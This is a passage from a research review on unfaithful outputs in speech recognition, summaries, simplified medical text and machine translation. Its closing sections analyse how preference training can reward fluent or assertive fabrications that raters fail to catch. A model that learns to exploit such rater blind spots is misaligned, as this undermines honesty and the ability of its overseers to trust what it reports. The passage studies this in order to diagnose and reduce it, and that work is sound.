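To develop the adjustment, the researchers identified directions in the decoder's internal activity that distinguished clips with invented text from clips that Whisper correctly left blank. They then removed the activity along those directions during transcription. Applied to every recording, this almost eliminated invented text in clips without speech, but it also made Whisper reject one in ten recordings of real speech.

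For recordings with long pauses, a separate voice detector looks like the best choice. It cuts out silence and noise before transcription, so the decoder never has to produce text for them. In the noisy recordings that Barański and colleagues built, a good detector reduced the word error rate from 105% to 8%. (The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of inserted words.) But a detector can't prevent a wrong guess about a mumbled word, because it correctly passes the mumble on as speech.

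Filtering out stock phrases takes little computation but is less reliable. The filter removes only invented phrases that someone has seen before, and it also deletes those phrases when people really say them.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that retraining the model reduced text invented for non-speech by more than 80%, with almost no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the encoder's internal activity instead of retraining. Their strongest setting cut the rate of invented text on a large set of non-speech clips from 87% to 27%. WER on clear English speech rose from 2.1% to 3.7%, but the share of wrong characters on one Chinese test set rose from 9% to 60%, so a developer who checked only English would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

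Zolkepli shows that training a model not to invent words can also make it miss real speech. A version of Whisper whose training included non-speech audio produced words for 9% of non-speech sounds, compared with 90% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. It had become less likely to output text whether or not anyone was speaking.

To train models to distinguish spoken phrases from invented ones, he collected phrases that Whisper often invents, generated recordings of synthetic voices saying them, and mixed these with non-speech clips whose correct transcript was empty. He then trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced invented text on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

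The best model still produced words for 48% of the clips without voices, down from nearly 100%. It recovered 83% of spoken phrases, up from 70%. The word error rate on clear English speech rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and the error rate across 58 languages also rose.

Xu and colleagues added a component to recognizers built on language models, training it to estimate how uncertain the sound is and using its estimates to guide the decoder. Their system produced text for only 4.5% of the difficult noise clips, and its accuracy on ordinary speech was competitive. They also trained the system on many hours of pure noise, which may account for some of the gain.

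Kuang and colleagues changed the decoding rule and left the model as it was. At each step, their method keeps only tokens at least 55% as probable as the most likely one, then picks the one that best matches the audio. This stopped 39% to 57% of the failures they had collected, depending on the recognizer, and changed error rates on ordinary speech by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Stopping a failure did not always produce a faithful transcript. Of 3,997 outputs that the researchers' detector no longer flagged as the original failure, only 29% were faithful. Another 52% had ordinary recognition errors, and most of the rest still contained an invention or a similar failure. When the researchers ignored the language model's probabilities and chose tokens by acoustic match alone, the word error rate rose by more than 600 percentage points. Their acoustic score was crude, but the result shows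 why developers can't simply discard those probabilities.

### Cleaned-up and corrected transcripts

Some departures from the spoken words are acceptable. Most readers of meeting minutes don't want every "um", and a transcript without them can be faithful to what the speaker meant. But a clinician assessing a patient's speech may need the hesitations, and a lawyer may care that a witness paused before answering.

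Whisper sometimes tidies speech without being instructed to. *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?* (Dolev, Lutz and Aepli, 2024) tested it on mock clinical interviews in Swiss German, which it transcribed into Standard German. The output was more concise than the speech. Whisper often omitted words such as "halt" and "einfach", which add tone more than content, but it also shortened one speaker's "a bit of both" to "both".

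Other, worse changes turned "something small" into "something huge" and moved the time a speaker got up from quarter past six to 4:15. Four of the 16 transcripts contained a sentence that matched nothing in the recording.

Even so, 28 German speakers gave the output average scores of 4.39 for fluency and 4.36 for preserving the meaning, on a scale of 1 to 5. The scores may be fair for most sentences, and the raters gave low marks to "huge" and 4:15. But they compared pairs of matching sentences from the reference and the output, a method poorly suited to catching an invented sentence, which has no match in the reference.

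Some developers add a separate language model to correct the recognizer's output. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) tested this on West Frisian, a language spoken in the northern Netherlands. The language model received the recognizer's five best candidate transcripts and either chose one or wrote its own version, which could include words found in none of them. Qwen3 had a WER of 14.7% when choosing a candidate and 13.8% when writing its own version after seeing three examples.

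Freedom to rewrite therefore made the transcripts more accurate on average. But a corrector that sees only text cannot check an unusual word against the sound, and it may in effect reapply an expectation that the recognizer has already applied. In the nurse example, suppose the sound favors "ten" by 100 to 1. After the expectation of 12 to 1 for "two", the recognizer still favors "ten" by about 8 to 1. If the corrector applies that expectation again, "two" comes out ahead. WER still falls if the corrector fixes ten misspellings and makes one correct dose wrong.

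### Medicine and the courts

Koenecke and colleagues note that speech recognition is used in medical care and in the surveillance of prisoners. They warn that an invented sentence in a courtroom transcript or a prison phone call could influence a decision about a defendant, and that automated patient notes could list drugs nobody prescribed. They also say that some companies transcribe video interviews and use software to score job applicants. They add that if the transcripts are worse for people with speech impairments, this may violate American disability law.

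These are warnings about possible harm. Their experiments document the invented text itself and do not trace its effects on any patient or defendant.

The Swiss interviews were preparation for a suicide-prevention study with patients at a psychiatric clinic in Zurich. In one of them, a woman talked about her mother's death, and the transcript added a remark about "my wife, whom I loved so much". Dolev and colleagues still recommend Whisper for transcribing Swiss German, but advise users to check the recording when in doubt.

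That advice works only if something in the transcript makes the reader doubt it. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can easily work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins". But a grammatical, plausible sentence about a patient's wife gives the reader no reason to check the recording, which may no longer exist.

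## Summaries and plain-language versions that change the source

A transcript should preserve what the speaker said, but a summary has to leave out most of its source, and a plain-language version has to replace hard words with easy ones. Because these changes are expected, it is harder to decide what counts as an error and what caused it. If a patient-friendly version of a scan report gets the diagnosis wrong, the cause could be the attempt to make it readable or short, or a weak model that would have made the same mistake at any reading level.

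### Error rates in current summaries

The rate of over 70% that Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 is now mainly of historical interest. Recent figures are lower but vary widely because they count different things. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, cite a test of news summaries with misrepresentation rates of 15% for GPT models, 17% for Perplexity, 27% for Microsoft's Copilot and 34% for Google's Gemini.

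Belem and colleagues found that five small and mid-sized models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims when reworking whole academic abstracts. The models made claims more certain at least three times as often as less certain. For radiology reports, the rate of change was 2% to 5%. The researchers have not yet checked this document-level scoring against human judgments.

Rates of outright fabrication are harder to compare over time. In 2025, Tamber and colleagues wrote that fabrication was still frequent, even in leading models. Vectara, which publishes a leaderboard of how often models fabricate in summaries, has since moved to a larger and harder set of documents designed to challenge models such as GPT-5, so a model's rates on the old and new sets can't be compared.

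Evidence from systems in daily use suggests that omissions may matter more than inventions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analyzes 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on automatic summaries of patients' records. The comments were mostly positive, and the physicians complained more often about missing or confusing information than about invented information. But one summary described a patient's moderate narrowing of a heart valve as severe, which could lead to the wrong treatment. The comments can include only the errors that busy physicians noticed.

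### Overgeneralized science

Peters and Chin-Yee studied a subtler kind of change, in which a summary draws a broader conclusion than its source. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of these things:

- made a claim about a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
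- used the present tense, where a past-tense claim would have been limited to the people studied
- recommended an action

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. These are the shares of summaries that did, with three different prompts:

| Model | Simple request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
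| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries less accurate for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test this.

Explicitly instructing models to avoid distortion can help. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. This cut the share of distorted sentences from 51% to 40% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64% to 42% for news versions. Only the instruction about certainty removed the bias towards overconfidence, mostly by balancing overconfident errors with underconfident ones, and about 40% of sentences were still distorted.

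Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones. Experts wrote the human summaries for other experts, though, and a university press office might have done worse. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people inflate around 30% of scientific findings when passing them on through the media.

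Some of the broader conclusions could mislead a doctor. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary dropped the dose, the comparison and the time frame, and added a safety claim that was not in the trial's stated conclusion.

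Other changes are much milder. DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the abstract had "was associated". Peters and Chin-Yee count this the same as the invented safety claim, so their rates don't show how often summaries were false. They also did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. The effect on readers is uncertain too, since *Generics in science communication* (2026) finds that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret claims without quantities.

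Nobody asked the models for simpler language, so a target reading level can't explain these results. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that preference training makes models more likely to give confident, widely applicable answers, though their study can't separate this from other differences between models. The results for Claude count against any simple generalization about newer models. No version of Claude tested produced summaries that differed significantly from the originals, although the 40% rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was twice that of the abstracts, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

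Abstracts can omit some of a paper's caution, so even a faithful summary of an abstract can overstate the paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section.

### What each easier version loses

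Most studies of simplified text measure readability with a formula. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, one of the most common, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The formula takes no account of the source, so deleting an important qualifier can improve the score as much as replacing a hard word. Here is an invented finding with three successively easier versions:

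| Version | Words | Grade | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among adults over 60 with insomnia, a daily walk was associated with modestly improved sleep after eight weeks and may reduce the need for medication. | 25 | 15.4 | |
| In older adults with insomnia, a daily walk improved sleep and may reduce the need for medication. | 17 | 10.5 | The exact age group, the eight weeks, the small size of the effect and the caution about cause |
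| Daily walks help older people sleep and cut the need for pills. | 12 | 3.8 | The insomnia and the "may" |
| Walk each day to sleep without pills. | 7 | 0.6 | The age group, and the fact that this was a finding and not advice |

Deleting only "modestly" from the original lowers its grade by a full year. But a writer who is allowed more words can keep nearly everything:

> People over 60 who had trouble sleeping took part in a study. Those who walked each day slept a little better after eight weeks. Daily walks may also reduce their need for medicine.

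This version has 33 words and a grade of 5.5, so it is much easier than the original, and it is more faithful than any version in the table. The losses here come mainly from shortening, but systems often simplify and shorten at once. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that rewrites Russian texts for three levels of language learner. Its output was less similar to the source at easier levels, most noticeably for scientific texts, but it was also considerably shorter.

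### Errors in simplified medical text

Medical text is the best-studied case, because hospitals want patients to be able to read their own reports and clinicians can check the results.

In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 20 British guidelines on preparing and giving injectable medicines. Three pharmacists then compared each subsection with the original. The ASCO Post describes a study led by Philipp Prucker, a radiologist in Munich, in which radiologists reviewed simplified CT reports. *Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging* tested GPT-4 on 93 reports of spine scans.

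| Material | Additions | Omissions | Alterations and other inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug guidelines (share of subsections) | 5% | 20% | 12% |
| CT reports | 3% | 7% | 6% |
| Spine reports | not counted separately | 35% major, 20% minor | 6% major, 3% minor |

Omissions were the most common error in all three studies. The rates for the guidelines count anything that at least one pharmacist flagged. All three pharmacists agreed on only eight omissions and on none of the additions or alterations.

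Some changes were still alarming. In the guidelines, "hypotension" (low blood pressure) became "hypertension" (high blood pressure), and a concentration in "mg/mL" became an amount in "mg". Some new wording made a possible side effect sound probable.

The rewriting that introduced these errors hardly made the guidelines more readable. Their average grade level fell from 12.3 to 12.0 on one formula and did not change significantly on Flesch-Kincaid. The pharmacists found the new versions easier to understand more often than the old ones, but they noted that GPT-4 sometimes made the text easier by leaving out information.

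For two drugs, Jones and colleagues also had versions that people had revised after user testing, and these were easier to read than GPT-4's. For voriconazole, an antifungal drug, GPT-4's version lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 10.5 to 10.3, while the user-tested version scored 7.9. In an earlier study, guidelines revised this way increased the rate of error-free intravenous treatment 2.5 times, so an easier text can also be safer to use.

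The spine reports became about three grades easier to read, while their average length fell only from 412 words to 400. The omissions may still be due to condensing, because explaining terms such as "stenosis" takes space and can leave less room for the original findings.

Broader reviews are more reassuring. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* pools 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports and 508 evaluators, 387 of them laypeople. According to *LLMs Simplify Radiology Reports for Patients*, patients felt they understood the simplified reports much better, and clinicians rated them highly for accuracy and completeness, though a small proportion of the errors were clinically significant. Another review, *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, reports relevant fabrications and distorted qualifiers in about 2% to 7% of outputs. Nearly all of the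 38 pooled studies used OpenAI's models, so they are weak evidence about other models.

### Reading level, shortening or a weak model

The most informative experiments keep the model and source the same and change only the kind of text requested. Belem and colleagues asked five models for either a paraphrase of a radiology sentence or a simple version for patients. These are the shares of outputs that changed the certainty:

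| Model | Paraphrase | Simple version for patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 38% | 26% |

For four of the five, simplifying changed the certainty less often than paraphrasing did. Rewriting is therefore risky even when nobody asks for easier language, and repeated rewriting can increase the risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

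Style can matter more than reading level. All five models distorted certainty more often when they rewrote scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* than when they paraphrased them, by 5 to 27 percentage points. Differences in length did not fully explain this. The distortion rate was 24% in human-written news versions of the same findings, compared with 44% to 75% in the models' versions, although the journalists may have had more information.

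These results cover only certainty, and simplification could still cause more omissions or other errors. *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (2023) looks at consistency with the source more generally, using a small model that summarized the same news articles for four kinds of reader. One version learned from example summaries, and another received further training with a reward for hitting the requested reading level. FactCC, an automatic metric of faithfulness, gave these scores:

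| Intended reader | Trained on examples | Also rewarded for reading level |
|---|---|---|
| 11-year-old | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Middle school | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| High school | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| College | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The summaries that were easiest to read scored lowest for faithfulness, and the readability reward lowered scores at every reading level. The easiest summaries also scored lowest on a second metric, UniEval, but the reward made almost no difference there. These summaries reused less of the source's wording, which can lower a faithfulness score even when the meaning is intact.

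The clearest loss was of information. Human raters compared the summaries, and ratings started at 25 and rose or fell with each comparison. With the readability reward, summaries for 11-year-olds ended with an informativeness rating of 8, compared with 26 for those for college students.

Harder versions also contained errors. One article described the footballers Neymar and Dani Alves watching a basketball game. A summary for young readers left out Alves, while in the college version Neymar attended with his "team-mates", although the article mentioned only one.

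Lee (2025) used 500 CT and MRI reports to look for the point at which simplification begins to reduce accuracy. According to the review of radiologist–patient communication, accuracy held only at about an 11th-grade reading level, well above the 7th-grade level recommended for informed consent. This is some of the most direct evidence that making a text more readable can make it less accurate.

But the threshold probably depends on the model. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, three models rewrote the same 60 reports, and two radiologists checked for critical errors, meaning ones that could seriously harm patients, such as naming the wrong cancer. According to RT Medical, all three models had an eighth-grade reading level as their target and produced similarly readable text. Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B made critical errors in 8.3% to 10% of reports, and GPT-4o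 made none. With only 60 reports, GPT-4o's true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, but the results suggest that much of the problem came from using weaker models.

Using a larger model may reduce distortion but doesn't eliminate it. Among the Claude models that Belem and colleagues tested, distortion in news versions fell from 75% for the smallest to 56% for the largest. Among the GPT models, the largest did no better than the smallest.

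Explanations written without a source show whether simple language leads to false statements. In *Unlocking the Ability of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Communication*, Amin, Skaggs and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to explain 200 childhood conditions and symptoms at four reading levels. Specialists left 93.5% of the explanations unchanged at the easiest level, compared with 95% to 95.5% at the others. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* reports that controlling the reading level of answers about eye problems had little effect on accuracy for GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. A smaller model did worse, particularly under explicit readability limits.

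These studies measure factuality, which is in one respect an easier test than faithfulness because a writer with no source can leave out a difficult point. Someone simplifying a patient's report has to deal with whatever the radiologist found. The easiest explanations that Amin and colleagues selected had a median of 97 words, against 357 for the hardest.

### Systems scored on both measures

BioLaySumm, a competition for systems that summarize biomedical articles for the public, scores readability and factuality separately. Its factuality scores come from AlignScore and SummaC, which measure how faithful a summary is to the article. *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2023 Shared Task on Lay Summarization* (2023) found that few systems in the first round did well on relevance, readability and factuality together.

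Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task on Lay Summarization*, see inherent conflicts between the three. These are five of the entries in the main task:

| Entry | Flesch-Kincaid grade | AlignScore | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTN_Bio | 10.5 | 0.589 | 0.549 |
| SUWMIT (ranked first) | 11.7 | 0.750 | 0.682 |
| Llama 3 baseline | 12.2 | 0.722 | 0.644 |
| MetinOZU | 16.5 | 0.881 | 0.920 |
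| RainCityNLP | 16.7 | 0.612 | 0.653 |

CUTN_Bio and MetinOZU fit a tradeoff between readability and faithfulness, but RainCityNLP's output was hard to read and not especially faithful. Across all entries, excluding one duplicate, the rank correlation between reading difficulty and faithfulness was only 0.13 with AlignScore and 0.07 with SummaC.

A tradeoff appears if one looks only at the top entries. The correlation between difficulty and AlignScore was 0.53 among the top eleven, and 0.77 among the top eleven that *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2024 Shared Task on the Lay Summarization* (2024) lists for the previous year. This is probably the same selection effect as among the best translation systems, because the overall ranking averages the criteria.

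Copying probably contributes too. MetinOZU tried inserting important sentences from the article into its summaries. Sentences from a biology paper are hard to read, but copying them raises AlignScore and SummaC scores.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (2025) compares ordinary simplifications with versions tied more closely to the source, and finds that the closer versions were more accurate but often more complex. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) warns that similarity to the source does not prove that the meaning was preserved, and recommends that experts edit simplified drafts to restore terminology and the proper strength of claims.

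Some systems improved both readability and faithfulness. SUWMIT, a tuned Llama model of about the same size as the Llama baseline, produced text that was easier to read and more faithful by both metrics. Its developers included target reading levels in its instructions and used a decoding method meant to improve factuality. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes another way to pursue both aims, in which Gemini models repeatedly revise a simplifier's instructions using separate scores for readability and fidelity. The fidelity check covers both dropped and added claims.

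*Shared Task at Biolaysumm2025* (Gupta and Krishnamurthy, 2025) reports that adding definitions of medical terms improved both readability and factual consistency. In the competition's results, the system's summaries had a reading grade level of 14.6 without outside definitions and 11.2 with them. For factual consistency, SummaC rose from 0.509 to 0.537, but AlignScore fell from 0.695 to 0.614. The two versions were tested on partly different articles. The definitions came from a medical database, not the articles, so they count as additions under the strict definition of faithfulness.

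## What human raters and reward models prefer

How much preference training could reduce faithfulness depends partly on how often people choose a fluent fabrication over a faithful text, and on what reward models learn from those choices.

### Choices between summaries

OpenAI has released a large set of human choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, looked for patterns in 5,000 of them. They had GPT-4 label every summary for fluency, whether it served the same purpose as the post, how many unsupported facts it contained, and several other features. For each pair, they dropped any label that both summaries shared.

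They then treated the remaining labels like players in a tournament. Every label of the chosen summary counted as beating every label of the rejected one, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into a strength *p* for each label. The estimated chance that label *i* beats label *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Serving the same purpose as the post was the strongest label, at 0.0742. Fluency ranked fourth at 0.0428, and having no fabrications ranked seventh at 0.0377. Having more than two fabrications was the weakest label, at 0.0067.

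Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on summaries that people had rated one at a time, for Reddit posts and for news articles. Putting their strengths into the formula gives these odds:

| | Reddit, direct choices | Reddit, ratings | News, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent beats fabrication-free | 53% | 65% | 50% or less |
| Very long beats fabrication-free | 47% | 53% | 75% |
| Fabrication-free beats two fabrications | 73% | 75% | 75% |
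| Fabrication-free beats more than two | 85% | 74% | 82% |

Labels that both summaries share drop out of the comparison, so "fluent" is weighed directly against "fabrication-free" only when one summary is fluent but fabricates and the other is faithful but not fluent. The editor in the bridge example faces this choice, and the 53% result is close to an even split. For news, length mattered far more than either fluency or the absence of fabrication.

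The label for a single fabrication was in neither the ten strongest nor the ten weakest. Its strength in the direct choices was therefore between 0.0171 and 0.0316, so the fabrication-free label would beat it only 54% to 69% of the time.

The method is crude. It assumes that all of the winning summary's labels beat all of the loser's, which Hu and colleagues call a strong assumption. If people choose a summary because it is longer, its fluency gets as much credit as its length. Fluent summaries also tended to have fewer fabrications, which makes the effects of fluency and fabrication hard to separate. GPT-4's judgments about fabrication were right 89% of the time in a manual check, and wrong labels pull the labels' estimated strengths closer together. The method also counts a hesitant choice as much as a firm one, although people called the winner only "possibly" or "likely" better in about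 half of the pairs.

Fluency's small lead in the direct choices is therefore weak evidence. The penalty for several fabrications is more believable because it is large in all three sets.

### What lowers an overall score

Hosking and colleagues instead measured how much each kind of error lowers an overall score. Their 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, taken from four language models and from human-written references. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

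Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and "inconsistency" lowered it much less. Inconsistency here means misrepresenting information in the request, which is close to unfaithfulness.

Fluency errors had no measurable effect, but only about 1% of the texts contained any. The study therefore can't show whether people would choose a fluent fabrication over a clumsy but faithful text. It suggests that when nearly every output is grammatical, as is now normal, people choose based on other qualities.

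The low weight on inconsistency is also ambiguous, since the scorers may have noticed the errors and not minded much, or may not have noticed them. The regression can't distinguish these explanations because people other than the scorers marked the errors. If only a third of the scorers noticed an error, its estimated effect on the scores would be about a third of its effect on the scores of those who noticed it.

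The crowdworkers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these scores were more closely related to the marked errors than were the scores of people who had not been asked to look for errors. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming. Some of the difference would be expected even without priming, since a person who dislikes a text may both score it lower and mark more errors in it.

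They found direct evidence of that habit. As an attention check, they included some texts that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. But the raters also marked the misplaced texts as factually wrong or self-contradictory more often, although neither error depends on the request.

### Confident wording

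In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in an assertive, cautious, simple or complex style. Crowdworkers again marked the errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves, about 60 texts per style, to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of texts that misrepresented the request, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Found by crowdworkers | Found by researchers | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
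|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 58% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Simple | 4.1% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Complex | 2.4% | 10.2% | 24% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 13% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, but the crowdworkers found nearly the fewest there. The same was true of factual errors, which the crowdworkers found in 2.2% of assertive texts and the researchers in 24.6%.

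The last column is a rough estimate of how often crowdworkers catch an unfaithful text. It is probably too high, since they may have flagged some faithful texts. It is also imprecise, because with about 60 texts per style, each of the researchers' rates is based on only about ten errors. The gap between cautious and assertive texts is still wide enough to take seriously.

Texts rated as more assertive also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68 across all the texts. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises the score, since good answers may simply sound more confident. Models of similar quality also differed in assertiveness. Command 52B sounded less assertive than its peers, while Llama 2, which had undergone RLHF, sounded more assertive.

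If a confident tone raises the score, raters who don't check the source would tend to reward dropped hedges, such as "will reopen" where the engineer said "may reopen".

### Crowdworkers and experts

Developers could hire better raters, such as professional translators, who can read the source. Many crowdworkers can't do this well, and their ratings differ a lot from those of professional translators.

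Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared crowdworkers, experts and language models as judges of answers with planted flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities significantly improved the language models' judgments, particularly of factual accuracy, but not the crowdworkers'.

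The crowdworkers' result suggests that asking raters about accuracy isn't enough if they can't easily check it. These answers had no source document, so raters had to know the facts or look them up. Checking a summary is easier, at least when the source is short. OpenAI's raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, which may be why they penalized repeated fabrication so heavily.

### Readers of mistranslations

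Most people who use machine translation can't read the source, so they can judge fluency but not accuracy. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how this affects trust. They showed 89 American readers five machine-translated news passages and asked after each one how much they trusted the system. Readers then saw a human translation of the passage and could revise their rating. The fourth machine translation was either good, disfluent, or fluent but misleading.

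The disfluent passage lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading passage lowered it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change among readers who saw a good translation.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The disfluent passage was so garbled that half of the otherwise attentive readers got a simple question about its meaning wrong, so it doesn't represent translations that are awkward but usable. Only 28 people saw the misleading passage, and the study used only one example of each type. The researchers also didn't check whether readers understood the human version well enough to realize that the machine version was misleading.

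Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, ran a larger experiment in which translation errors could lead people to the wrong answer. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. They read her messages in Spanish with an English translation and picked the photograph that matched each one. One message said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

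Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error, while those who knew some Spanish noticed bad English but not wrong meanings. In the two less proficient groups, misleading translations led more people to the wrong photograph without making them less confident.

Visitors who knew no Spanish didn't reliably notice even the bad English, although other English speakers had spotted it without seeing the Spanish. This suggests that readers don't always penalize clumsy wording. Perhaps they expect machine translations to be a little odd and make allowances.

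The visitors learned after each choice whether they had been right. By the end, those who had seen misleading translations were about as reluctant to use the system again as those who had seen disfluent ones, averaging 2.90 and 2.81 on a five-point scale. Visitors who had seen errors of meaning that didn't affect the choice of photograph averaged 3.00. These differences are small, but errors of meaning did reduce trust once people had experienced their effects. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations because they didn't know how to check them, not because they were confident in them.

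### How often raters must catch fabrications

Whether raters' choices reward fabrication depends on how much they like the fabricated text, how much they dislike fabrication when they notice it, and how often they notice it.

Suppose a rater compares a fabricated output with a faithful one. The fabricated output is smoother, which is worth 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the rater notices the fabrication, the output loses 3. (Both numbers are invented.) If raters notice with probability *q*, the fabricated output wins with probability

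$$P(\text{win}) = (1-q)\,\sigma(0.5) + q\,\sigma(0.5 - 3) \approx 0.622 - 0.547\,q$$

An unnoticed fabrication wins 62% of the time and a noticed one wins 8%. Setting the total to 0.5 gives

$$q^* = \frac{0.622 - 0.5}{0.547} \approx 0.22$$

So if raters catch fewer than about 22% of fabrications, the fabricated output wins more than half of the comparisons, even though every rater strongly dislikes fabrication. Other assumptions give other thresholds:

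| Advantage from fluency | Loss if caught | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 22% |
| 1 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | Unlimited | 20% |

Once raters dislike fabrication this much, making them dislike it more hardly helps. Even if they rejected every fabrication they noticed, they would still need to notice 20% of them. It helps much more if raters notice more fabrications or compare outputs that are equally fluent.

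The rough catch rates from Hosking and colleagues fall on both sides of the 22% threshold. With an advantage of 0.5 and a loss of 3, fabricated outputs would win about 55% of comparisons when assertive, 44% when the model had no style instruction, and 30% when cautious.

Small majorities can have large effects in training. A reward model that learned only these averages would score the assertive fabrication about 0.2 points above the faithful text. In the RLHF formula from the first section, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model equally likely to write either, the best solution would make the fabricated text about seven times as likely as the faithful one. If the fabricated text won only 44% of comparisons, it would become about a tenth as likely as the faithful one. A modest change in how well raters check could therefore determine whether training encourages or suppresses fabrication.

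The calculation leaves out false alarms. If raters also wrongly flag 5% of faithful outputs and penalize them as much as the unfaithful ones they flag, the threshold rises from 22% to 26%. Raters who find more errors in texts they dislike might wrongly flag clumsy outputs especially often.

Raters catch some fabrications more easily than others. They will notice a wrong surname in the first line more often than an invented detail near the end. A reward model that learned this difference would penalize obvious fabrications and reward subtle ones.

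Finally, it assumes that the fabricated output is the more fluent one. In OpenAI's comparisons, fluent summaries tended to be more faithful, so in many pairs raters don't have to choose between fluency and faithfulness.

### Not noticing or not minding

Perhaps raters dislike fabrication but often miss it. Most of the evidence fits this explanation at least as well as the conclusion that people value style over truth. Summaries with more than two fabrications, which are hard to miss, did worst in the direct choices that Hu and colleagues studied. Museum visitors who knew Spanish well noticed the wrong meanings, and the misleading translations didn't lower their accuracy.

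Some evidence suggests that people also care less about accuracy than they should. Martindale and Carpuat's readers saw a correct translation next to the misleading one and still barely lowered their trust. In direct choices between Reddit summaries, people favored matching the post's purpose over having no fabrications an estimated 66% of the time. That preference may be reasonable, because a summary that turns a request for advice into a statement of fact has lost something important even if every detail is right.

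A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would be to point out the fabrication to half of the raters before they choose. If those raters reliably chose the faithful output instead, the problem would be that raters don't check outputs against the source.

The right fix depends on whether raters miss fabrications or notice them and don't mind. If they miss them, developers can give raters more time, shorter passages or highlighted claims, or choose raters with expertise in the source language. If they notice and don't mind, better checking won't help, and developers would have to reward faithfulness separately. The reason doesn't affect a model trained on the raters' choices, because it learns only from which output they chose.

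### What reward models add

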